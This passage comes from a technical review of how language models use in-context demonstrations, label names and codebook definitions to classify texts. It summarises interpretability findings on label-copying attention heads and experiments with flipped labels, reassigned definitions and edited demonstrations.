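Gao and Gao's explanation is a gate that opens when some label has appeared at least twice. In Qwen, sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and other heads pool this information into a signal at the final arrow. The signal affects how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt. A head's attention must add up to 100%, and a head with nothing to copy puts most of it on that token, the "attention sink". The share m that goes to labels of the right category is

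m = n × e^L ÷ (n × e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, and n is the number in the query's category. L is the match score of their labels, S is the sink's score, and r covers the rest of the prompt. Labels of other categories have a score of zero, so each adds 1 to the denominator.

If two of four demonstrations match, with L = 2, S = 4 and r = 0, the head puts 21% of its attention on the matching labels. In one Qwen head, adding the repeat signal lowered the sink's score by 3.25 relative to the matching labels. If S falls by that much in this example, to 0.75, the matching labels' share rises to 78%.

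The formula fitted most heads on prompts with twelve demonstrations but failed on prompts with eighteen, where it predicted too much attention to the matching labels. One head gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Additional demonstrations mostly spread the same attention over more labels.

The evidence for the gate is uneven across models. Adding the signal by hand to prompts without repeats raised the margin in all three models, but in Qwen the effect was clear only at double strength (0.78 nats, compared with −0.34 for a random signal). Disabling the sixteen repeat detectors changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen. Llama's gate is also weaker, since Llama answered with one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

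These prompts also differ from a normal prompt with one demonstration per category. To remove repeated labels while keeping four demonstrations, the researchers gave every demonstration its own label, so two sentences about food had different labels. That might reasonably make a model less confident in its answer. The 20% figure comes from prompts with one demonstration per category, but those prompts have fewer demonstrations as well as no repeated labels.

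Having fewer demonstrations can by itself lower accuracy. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested patterns of random words such as A B A, where the model must repeat the first word. Gemma 2-2B got 17% right after one example and 93% after four, even though every example contained a repeated word. The attention heads responsible were active from the first example and gradually grew stronger. Wessel's task has no category labels, so the result doesn't refute the gate, but it offers another reason for poor performance with one example.

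A gate may form because a single pairing in ordinary text is weak evidence of a rule. Gao and Gao tested this by training small transformers from scratch. When the demonstrations always predicted the query's label, no gate appeared, and the models did equally well with and without repeated labels. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. The model learned this version of the task in four of five training runs, and it developed a gate in all four.

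The findings suggest that a bare list with exactly one example per category may fail even if every example is good, though applying this to ordinary prompts is an inference. Listing the label names in the instructions, as is usual, might open the gate, because a label's first demonstration would then be its second appearance. Restricting the output to the listed labels could also help, because even without repeats Qwen gave the right label a slightly higher probability than the alternative, a difference of 0.24 nats. Gao and Gao tested neither remedy.

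### Labels that already mean something

Qwen's margin averaged 5.40 nats when the labels were the categories' own names, such as animal and food, and 1.62 nats when they were labels like foo and bar. To separate the influence of the demonstrations (D) from that of the words' meaning (W), Gao and Gao swapped the names, so that sentences about food had the label animal. The two influences then opposed each other, and the margin fell to 0.35. If the influences are additive, D + W = 5.40 and D − W = 0.35, so D is about 2.87 and W about 2.52.

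| Model | Demonstrations (D) | Word meaning (W) | W ÷ D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 |

All four model sizes had label-copying heads, opposing heads and a working gate. As size increased, the influence of the demonstrations grew relative to that of the words' meaning. The total effect of the heads that hold back the meaning also rose, from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, but four models are too few to establish that this caused the change. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, multiplied both influences by about 2.5 and hardly changed their ratio. The heads identified in the base model still accounted for 79% of D after tuning, while a random set accounted for none.

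*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports a related result in OPT-1.3B, an older model. Patching transferred the general kind of answer, such as a food or a sport, in every trial, but transferred a specific pairing from the prompt in only 62% of trials. Specific pairings transferred less often when the model already strongly favored a particular answer. When an institution redefines a familiar word such as "protest", the word's everyday meaning may therefore compete with the demonstrations.

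### Induction heads and task vectors

The label-copying heads are a variant of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. Gao and Gao's heads match the category of a sentence instead of a repeated word. Olsson and colleagues proposed that this looser matching explains most in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was correlational.

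Other researchers explain in-context learning through task vectors. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that a model often compresses its demonstrations into one list of numbers, called a task vector, that can replace them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traces similar vectors to a small set of attention heads, some of which do not appear to be induction heads.

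*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two explanations in twelve models from 2023 or earlier. Disabling the heads that produce these vectors sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that don't also produce these vectors reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

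This seems to conflict with Gao and Gao's account, but the tasks differ. Given a vector for "name the capital", a model can draw the answer from its weights, whereas the meaning of foo exists only in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) supports this distinction by showing that models trained with less incentive to copy still learned few-shot tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. A task vector alone is not enough when the answer has to come from the prompt. When Wessel inserted one into prompts without examples, accuracy rose from 1% to 86%, but it reached only 13% with the heads that retrieve the answer disabled.

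Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that separate attention heads recognise the set of labels and choose among them. Disabling the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the choosing heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Induction heads, which copy from the prompt, overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, so a copied label is not necessarily the right one. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) shows that models can strongly favour the displayed labels over a meaningful answer. When the labels were five nonsense words, models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability, and less than 0.2% to the meaningful answer "dog".

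In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that a model stores each demonstration separately. When they blocked the links between demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. The last two tasks needed later examples to draw on earlier ones, and sorting texts into easily confused categories might too.

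### New names for known distinctions

Copying a label by category works only if the model can tell the categories apart. For some rules, such as ones based on a word's third letter or on digits, Gao and Gao found no simple representation of the distinction at the final arrow, and the models never learned to use these rules, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. For word parity, another such rule, accuracy rose from 50% to 71% when the researchers inserted the missing class information by hand, so the later steps could evidently work once they had that information to match.

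The link between representation and success is a correlation across a handful of rules. It fits the previous section's finding that Llama-3-8B could not learn word groups defined by a random formula. In Gao and Gao's successful cases, the demonstrations gave a new name to a distinction the model could already make. Gao and Gao did not test whether demonstrations can shift the boundary of a familiar category, as a coding scheme does when it excludes supportive rallies from "protest".

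## Experiments that set demonstrations against label names and definitions

Most prompts combine label names with definitions, demonstrations or both, and normally all of these support the same answer. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correct answer which of them the model used. They can find out by changing one part of the prompt at a time, or by making the parts contradict each other. The label-copying circuit explains how a model could follow its demonstrations. The experiments below measure how far it does so when a label name or definition supports a different answer.

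### Random labels in older models

In the best-known experiment, published in 2022, Min and colleagues tested six language models that are now outdated, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used each model in two ways, computing either the probability of each label given the text or the probability of the text given each label. The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice questions, and a prompt usually contained 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data.

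The researchers then replaced every label in the demonstrations with one drawn at random from the task's own labels. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A random label is sometimes right by chance (half the time if there are two), so they also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these prompts kept 92 to 100% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. GPT-J's performance on classification dropped by nearly 10%, but it was still better than with no demonstrations.

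The gain must have come mostly from something other than correct labels. Replacing the demonstration texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from texts, but by at most 2 points when it predicted texts from labels. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels did about as badly as no demonstrations. The demonstrations evidently helped by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the format. A zero-shot prompt with label names would already have supplied some of this information.

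The datasets covered familiar tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and the models could already connect a glowing review with the word "positive". Min and colleagues warned that in-context learning may not work on a task whose link between inputs and labels the model has not already captured. A new category can be such a task, so their result does not justify careless labeling there, where the model may be able to learn the link only from the demonstrations. Even on familiar tasks, random labels sometimes hurt accuracy much more than the average drop suggests, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

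### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) made the demonstrations contradict the label names. They gave models 16 demonstrations per class on familiar two-class tasks and flipped a growing share of the labels, until every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance.

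Replacing meaningful label names with "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy a little in large models and a lot in small ones. On a hate speech dataset, two smaller models from OpenAI's Codex family stayed near 50%, but the largest exceeded 80%. Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. When the labels were flipped, however, the tuned PaLM models' accuracy never fell below the level of guessing, whereas an untuned one followed the flipped labels often enough to fall to 31%.

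Later work found that flipped labels also matter in smaller open models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon with as many demonstrations as its set-up allowed. Flipping the labels usually lowered a model's performance significantly if ordinary demonstrations had raised it above guessing. Min and colleagues' finding therefore does not always hold, even for familiar tasks.

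These results are also dated, and their categories are familiar ones with new names. A model can classify a review as usual and then swap the two labels.

### An audit with reassigned definitions

Mishra and colleagues applied the same idea to written definitions. Their audit keeps every codebook entry as it is but attaches it to a different label. With the two riot categories from the start of this report, the change looks like this:

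| Label | Original definition | Reassigned definition |
|---|---|---|
| RIOT | Two sizeable groups fight, or one informal crowd turns violent | People gather over a political event and violence follows |
| VIOLENT_PROTEST | People gather over a political event and violence follows | Two sizeable groups fight, or one informal crowd turns violent |

Suppose a report describes two student unions fighting with sticks. Under the reassigned codebook, the correct label is VIOLENT_PROTEST. A model that answers RIOT has kept the original mapping, perhaps because of the word's ordinary English meaning. With more than two categories, a model can also give a label that fits neither mapping.

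The researchers ran Mistral-7B without demonstrations on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets, using ten rearrangements. The datasets were BFRS, CCC and Manifesto, a set of sentences from party platforms labeled by policy position.

| Dataset | Labels | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
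| BFRS | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifesto | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking one of the eight CCC labels at random would match the new definition 12.5% of the time, so the definitions had no visible effect on protest events. On BFRS, about two thirds of the answers fitted neither mapping, which is weaker evidence than the CCC result that the model followed the original names. In a smaller test with 200 documents and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definition on 24.5% of CCC documents, 24.5% of BFRS documents and no Manifesto documents.

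Fine-tuning did not make the models follow definitions more closely. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset's human labels and repeated the audit. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 points, while agreement with the reassigned definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points. F1 under the original codebook improved in every case, so F1 alone would not show that the models had become harder to redirect.

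Similar tests by other groups are harder to interpret. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) reassigned label names to different definitions in a codebook for relations between political actors, and F1 against the new mapping was 0.06 to 0.19. But the prompts still contained parts of the old mapping. The instructions gave PROTEST as the answer for a protest that makes a request, even when the protest definition was under a different label. The models therefore received contradictory instructions, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so the low scores cannot measure the effect of familiar names alone.

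Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tested models with every possible assignment of definitions to labels. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right assignment and 0.74 on average with the wrong ones. They interpret such drops as a sign that models generally give priority to the definitions. If the scores were computed against the original labels, as the paper's examples suggest, the small drop shows nearly the opposite, because a model that always followed the wrong definitions would have scored below zero on average. On posts about mental health, sorted into four aspects of wellbeing, GPT-4's score halved from 0.35 to 0.17. The definitions seem to have had more influence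 there, possibly because the label names carried less meaning for the model.

### When demonstrations and definitions disagree

Mishra and colleagues next added demonstrations and varied their labels separately from the definitions. In each dataset they swapped one pair of labels, such as PROTEST and RALLY in CCC or ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM in BFRS. They retrieved the demonstrations by similarity and kept the same texts in the same order, so only the labels differed. The table gives weighted F1 on the test sets, scored against the swapped definitions.

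| Dataset and model | New definitions, no demonstrations | New definitions, demonstrations with old labels | New definitions, demonstrations with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, Mistral-7B | 0.325 | 0.415 | 0.529 |
| Manifesto, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.563 |
| CCC, Mistral-7B | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.567 |
| CCC, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| BFRS, Mistral-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.739 |
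| BFRS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.793 |

Demonstrations relabelled to match the new definitions gave F1 scores 0.114 to 0.401 higher than demonstrations that contradicted them. Adding matching demonstrations to the definitions alone raised F1 by between 0.127 and 0.494, a comparison that is probably more relevant to a user.

Some of this gain is unrelated to the exchange, because retrieved demonstrations also helped under the original codebook, where they changed the score by between −0.013 and +0.226. But in all six cases, they added 0.057 to 0.268 more under the new mapping than under the old one. The demonstrations got the model to use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, which the definitions could not do by themselves. The effect on Manifesto looks small partly because only about 18% of its documents belong to the exchanged pair, compared with 87% in CCC and 51% in BFRS.

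The contrast was sharper when Mishra and colleagues reassigned every label instead of a single pair. Mistral's F1 against the new mapping was between 0.021 and 0.025 when definitions and demonstrations conflicted, and between 0.485 and 0.704 when they agreed.

The middle column of the table corresponds to a mistake that institutions could easily make, in which a team rewrites its codebook but keeps labelled examples that follow the old rules. In three of the six cases, the model scored lower with these outdated demonstrations than with none. In the other three it scored higher, presumably because the demonstrations were still correct for every category outside the exchanged pair.

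Label names contributed to the resistance. When the researchers kept the conflict but replaced the category names with neutral identifiers, Mistral's score on CCC rose from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama's from 0.279 to 0.454. On BFRS, the same change raised scores by only about 0.03. The CCC names "protest" and "rally" seem to have firmer meanings for these models than the names in the BFRS codebook.

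Definitions can also protect a model against misleading demonstrations, but not reliably. When the demonstrations swapped the Manifesto labels for welfare and environmental policy and the prompt gave no other guidance, Llama-3.3-70B assigned the wrong one of the two labels to 71% of the affected documents. Adding the original codebook cut this to 9%. On BFRS, where the swapped labels were assassination and terrorism, adding the codebook only reduced the rate from 89% to 79%. It may have helped less there because assassination and terrorism overlap, while welfare and environmental policy are easy to tell apart from their names and definitions.

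### Similar examples, random examples and a simple vote

Under the original codebook, the demonstrations agree with the label names and definitions, so the results show how much demonstrations add. The categories are new only in that nobody fine-tuned the models on them. The retrieved demonstrations usually included the right category, but often missed it when it was rare. The table shows weighted F1 on the test sets. Every prompt contains the codebook, and "balanced" means that the randomly chosen demonstrations are spread across the categories.

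| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | Random | Balanced random | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, Mistral-7B | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.551 |
| Manifesto, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.481 | 0.570 |
| CCC, Mistral-7B | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.659 | 0.677 |
| CCC, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| BFRS, Mistral-7B | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.623 | 0.774 |
| BFRS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.703 | 0.806 |

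Similar demonstrations brought large gains on Manifesto and BFRS but almost none on CCC. The paper reports that random demonstrations gave lower F1 than similar ones in all 12 comparisons, which cover two models, three datasets and both the development and test sets. Compared with the codebook alone, random demonstrations helped on BFRS, made little difference on Manifesto and hurt on CCC.

The balanced column most closely matches the situation of someone who has just invented a category and can collect a few examples of each category but has no large archive to search. Those examples left the score about the same or slightly lower for five of the six combinations of dataset and model. The exception was Mistral-7B on BFRS, which gained 0.075. The codebook entries already include some examples, so the demonstrations had less to add than they would have had with a bare definition.

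Definitions added little once the prompt included similar demonstrations. Adding the codebook to a prompt that already had label names and retrieved demonstrations changed test F1 by between −0.051 and +0.022.

To find the source of the gain from retrieval, Mishra and colleagues removed the language model and gave each new text the most frequent label among the same retrieved texts, using similarity to break ties. This is nearest-neighbour classification, which does not use definitions. It achieved 74 to 75% of Mistral's gain from retrieval over the codebook-only prompt on Manifesto and 88 to 93% on BFRS.

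Those shares depend on the model. Llama-3.3-70B, the stronger model, did better with the codebook alone, and the same vote accounts for only about 35% of its gain on the Manifesto test set and 55% on BFRS. It evidently used more information from the demonstrations than a count of their labels.

One of the paper's prompts shows how the vote and the model can each choose the wrong label. The text to classify, from the manifesto of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, says that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. Its human label is MARKET_REGULATION. The eight retrieved sentences carry six different labels. The most similar one, about a successful Welsh economy, is labelled ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE, which was Mistral's answer. In a vote, two labels would have tied with two sentences each, and similarity would have broken the tie in favour of EQUALITY_POSITIVE. The only demonstration with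 the right label, about sharing wealth more fairly, came fourth.

The retrieved sentences in this prompt all name the same party. When the researchers excluded all examples that came from the same manifesto as the query, Mistral's test score fell from 0.551 to 0.483. Part of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from having labels for other passages in the same document, which a team starting on new documents would not have.

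### Whether a vote among neighbours learns a category

Nearest-neighbour classification learns in an ordinary sense, since it uses labelled texts to sort unlabelled ones correctly. Min and colleagues similarly distinguish two senses of learning in language models. By their account, the models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, but they did if it also includes adapting to the demonstrations' labels, texts and format.

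The vote has two weaknesses when a category is new. It needs labelled examples of the category close to each query, and a recently invented category rarely has them. It also reproduces earlier coders' decisions, even if the definition has since changed. If an institution decides that supportive rallies no longer count as protests, the neighbours of a supportive rally will still have the label PROTEST until somebody relabels them.

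The language models helped most when the retrieved texts had different labels. On BFRS reports whose retrieved texts all had the same label, the vote was right 97.7% of the time and both models 96.9%. In the quarter of reports where the two leading labels were closest, the vote fell to 49.3%, while Mistral reached 58.4% and Llama 63.4%. In such borderline cases, a reader would turn to the definitions and compare details. The results are consistent with the models doing something similar, but they don't prove it, because Mishra and colleagues compared results on subsets of the data without testing the cause.

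The audit and the crossed conditions do not show whether demonstrations can teach a new category boundary, because reassigning labels does not change which texts are grouped together. To exclude supportive rallies from "protest", for example, a model would have to split a group that it has always treated as one.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) comes nearer to this, although it varied definitions and not demonstrations. The researchers gave models datasets of toxic messages with a definition from a different dataset. Narrow definitions covered only attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion, while broad ones covered anything rude or discouraging. With the narrow definitions, the models flagged too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and with two broad ones they flagged too many, by 9 to 13. So a written definition can shift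 the boundary of a familiar concept, even though the definitions in the audit rarely got a model to exchange one name for another. The models reported roughly the same confidence, 85 to 91%, whether or not the definition suited the data, so a user could not detect a mismatch from their confidence.

### Demonstrations on top of a correct definition

Casanova and colleagues also tested whether demonstrations help when the prompt already contains a definition. They ran nine models on five toxicity datasets, with 1,000 messages from each. The definition of toxicity differs between datasets, so the categories are new in the same sense as an institution's own definition of a familiar idea. They chose the four demonstrations at random, balanced between toxic and harmless messages. Average accuracy was 80.3% with the label name only, 82.0% with the definition, 81.5% with the demonstrations and 81.6%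 with both.

On average, adding demonstrations to the definition did not improve accuracy. Four models improved by at most 1.3 points, two stayed the same, and three lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, falling from 80.1% to 75.4%.

The same study tried to measure how well a model's existing idea of a category fits the user's. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used software that scores similarity of meaning to compare the explanation with the dataset's definition. Models with a closer match were more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. If four demonstrations could replace a model's prior idea with the user's, this correlation should weaken once they are in the prompt. The correlation was 0.62 with demonstrations and 0.53 with demonstrations and a definition. The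 margins of error overlap, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the correlation weakened.

Casanova and colleagues report that prompting corrected only 34.8% of zero-shot errors, but this figure is a poor guide to what good examples can do because it pools all the prompts with added material, including those with deliberately unsuitable definitions. In a separate test that better isolates the demonstrations, they collected errors from six models and showed each model its earlier answer along with a few labelled examples. This corrected 7.5% of the errors. Adding the right definition raised the total to 16.3%, and adding a request to reconsider raised it to 18.7%. Seeing its earlier answer may have made a model more reluctant to change it, so a prompt without that answer might correct more errors.

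He et al. chose a harder task than detecting toxicity, which is a single yes-or-no judgement about a familiar concept. Their task has 15 labels and rules that everyday language doesn't convey. In their codebook, carrying out a hunger strike against the security forces is PROTEST, only announcing one is THREATEN, and ending one after negotiations is YIELD. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 examples.

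| Prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Label names only | 0.457 |
| Label names and one demonstration per label, each with a one-line reason | 0.490 |
| Label names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Short definitions with worked examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |

Adding fifteen demonstrations to the bare label names raised the score by 0.033, while adding short definitions raised it by 0.117. Definitions helped more in all four models. This makes sense for such rules, because you can state in one sentence that announced actions count as threats, but a reader shown a single threat has to guess which of its features mattered. The fullest prompt did best, but it added examples and rules together, so we can't tell how much of its extra 0.059 came from the examples.

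The prompts with demonstrations were also less stable. On a subset of 312 examples, reversing the order of the label list changed 35.4% of the answers. Reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% but barely affected overall accuracy. None of these prompts made full use of the codebook. An older system that turns the codebook's rules into hand-written statements and a decision tree scored 0.824 on the same data.

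Mohammadi and colleagues added demonstrations to expert definitions on several kinds of task. They tested GPT-4 and three smaller models from 2023 and 2024. Each cell below gives the Matthews correlation with the definition alone, then with demonstrations added.

| Model | e-SNLI (inference) | WellXplain (wellbeing) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.36 → 0.30 |
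| LLaMA-3 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.15 |
| Phi-3 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.62 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.39 | 0.12 → 0.14 |

Demonstrations helped three of the four models with the wellbeing categories, which have vague names (for example, "spiritual and emotional"). They lowered the scores of three models on hate speech. LLaMA-3's gain on wellbeing looks larger than it is because the definition had already lowered the model's score from 0.29 to 0.16.

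In another condition, Mohammadi and colleagues retrieved the labelled training examples most similar to each query and had the model write new definitions from them. On the wellbeing posts, this beat the fixed definition plus demonstrations for three of the four models, with GPT-4 scoring 0.55 compared with 0.46. It had no such advantage on hate speech.

Demonstrations should be most useful when the written definition leaves something out. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, argue that this is common, because coders often settle difficult cases in training sessions and never write down the outcome. They cite a codebook for statements about European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached a reliability score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43.

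A language model with a zero-shot prompt is in the same position as those independent coders. When its labels differ from the human labels, either the codebook or the human labels may be at fault. BFRS, the dataset where retrieved demonstrations helped most, is one of the two codebooks in which Tai and Li found incomplete or conflicting rules. Some of that gain may therefore come from demonstrations showing conventions missing from the codebook. Rewriting the faulty entries reduced the corresponding errors on new documents without added demonstrations.

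## Experiments in which correct demonstrations lower accuracy

Demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy even when all their labels are correct, not only when the labels follow an old codebook. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, using familiar tasks, mainly sentiment analysis, and no new categories. They changed the wording of the demonstrations. Wording matters for a new category because a team usually has only a few examples of it, and these may not resemble the texts the model will have to sort.

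### Correct and useful

In this study, a demonstration is correct if its label is the one the task assigns to its text: yᵢ = g(xᵢ), where g is the task's rule. Whether it is useful depends on the rest of the prompt and on the queries. For a set of demonstrations D, the utility of demonstration i is

utility of i = R(D without i) − R(D)

where R is the expected error rate on a given kind of query. If a prompt gets 10% of the queries wrong with the demonstration and 8% without it, the utility is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, so the demonstration does harm. A coder can check correctness by reading a single example, but measuring utility takes labelled queries of the kind the model will meet.

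The main illustration in the study uses negation. A prompt of this type could read:

> I can't say this film is wonderful. → negative
>
> I can't say the acting is dull. → positive
>
> I can say this is a beautiful place. →

Both labels are correct, but two different rules would produce them. One is to judge what the sentence means. The other is to find the word that expresses an opinion and give the opposite label, which makes the sentence about the beautiful place "negative". No example in the prompt contradicts this second rule, but a single ordinary sentence, such as "The music is lovely" with the label "positive", would.

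### Sentiment analysis with 32 demonstrations

Qiu and colleagues gave each model 32 demonstrations and replaced some with edited versions. They changed the sentiment with edits such as added negations, and they updated the labels to match. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, told the model to answer only "positive" or "negative". The table gives accuracy in percent on unedited sentences, averaged over 100 random selections.

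| Model | Zero-shot | 32 ordinary | 16 ordinary, 16 edited | 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

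Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% with no demonstrations to 66.0% with 32 correct ones, while the largest recent models hardly changed. With half the demonstrations unchanged, none of the 15 models in the study dropped below 95%, which fits the idea that ordinary sentences rule out the reversal rule. The task was very easy, though, and the zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests a test set of only about 110 sentences.

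The edited sentences themselves lowered accuracy, at least in the models with the largest losses, so a lack of good examples doesn't fully explain the drop. When the researchers replaced all 32 demonstration texts with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east," Llama-3.1-8B still scored 95.1% and the largest recent models scored 100%.

Choosing demonstrations by similarity would probably not have filtered out the edited sentences. When a keyword search picked the eight best matches to each query, 93% of the items it returned were the same before and after the edits.

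### Queries unlike the demonstrations

In an appendix, the researchers reversed the mismatch by running the same prompts on edited queries, so that the ordinary demonstrations were now the ones that differed from the text to classify.

| Model | Zero-shot | 32 ordinary | 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
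| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

On edited queries, which were worded in a different style, ordinary demonstrations lowered 11 of the 15 models below their zero-shot scores. Qwen3.5-9B fell by 38 points. On ordinary queries, the same demonstrations lowered only one model's score, by 0.2 points. The drop on edited queries is perhaps the more worrying result for practical users, because the demonstrations were plain, correctly labelled sentences that nobody designed to mislead. A likely reason for the drop is that an edited query shares most of its words with ordinary sentences that have the opposite label.

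Demonstrations that matched the edited queries raised nine models above their zero-shot scores, but not the smallest models. Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy fell to 15.8%, far below chance, so it must have been systematically giving the wrong label. It may have accounted for the negation and then reversed its answer again.

Qiu and colleagues account for these results with a quantity m, the share of the model's attention to its demonstrations (in a loose sense of influence) that goes to the edited ones. If 24 of 32 are edited and all have equal influence, m is 0.75. If each edited one has twice the influence of an ordinary one, m is 48/56, or 0.86. For an edited demonstration with influence w, they derive

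utility ≈ −[w × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − w)] × (change in error rate per unit of m)

The expression in square brackets is positive as long as some ordinary demonstrations remain. The demonstration is therefore harmful if the error rate rises with m, as it does for ordinary queries, and useful if the error rate falls, as it usually does for edited queries. This summarizes the results more than it explains them, because the researchers did not measure w. They also replaced demonstrations in groups rather than removing them one at a time, so they did not measure the utility of any single demonstration.

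A prompt for a new category could go wrong in a similar way if all its examples came from one source, or if it showed only the difficult exceptions because the obvious cases seemed not to need explaining. A model might then apply the exception to everything. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, but their results with mixed prompts suggest that including some ordinary cases could help.

### Logic and arithmetic problems

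The study also used logic questions from a benchmark called ProverQA. Each question lists some facts and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The eight demonstrations included worked reasoning. In the edited versions, the researchers added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises, which left the answers unchanged. These are the accuracies on the hardest questions, averaged over five runs:

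| Model | Zero-shot | 8 ordinary | 8 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B lost accuracy even with ordinary demonstrations. The losses were under two points, and the models gained 1.3 and 3.1 points on the medium questions, so this isn't strong evidence of harm. It does show that a strong model may already do as well without examples as with them. Demonstrations containing distractions usually helped less than clean ones, but most of the other models kept much of their gain even when all eight contained distractions.

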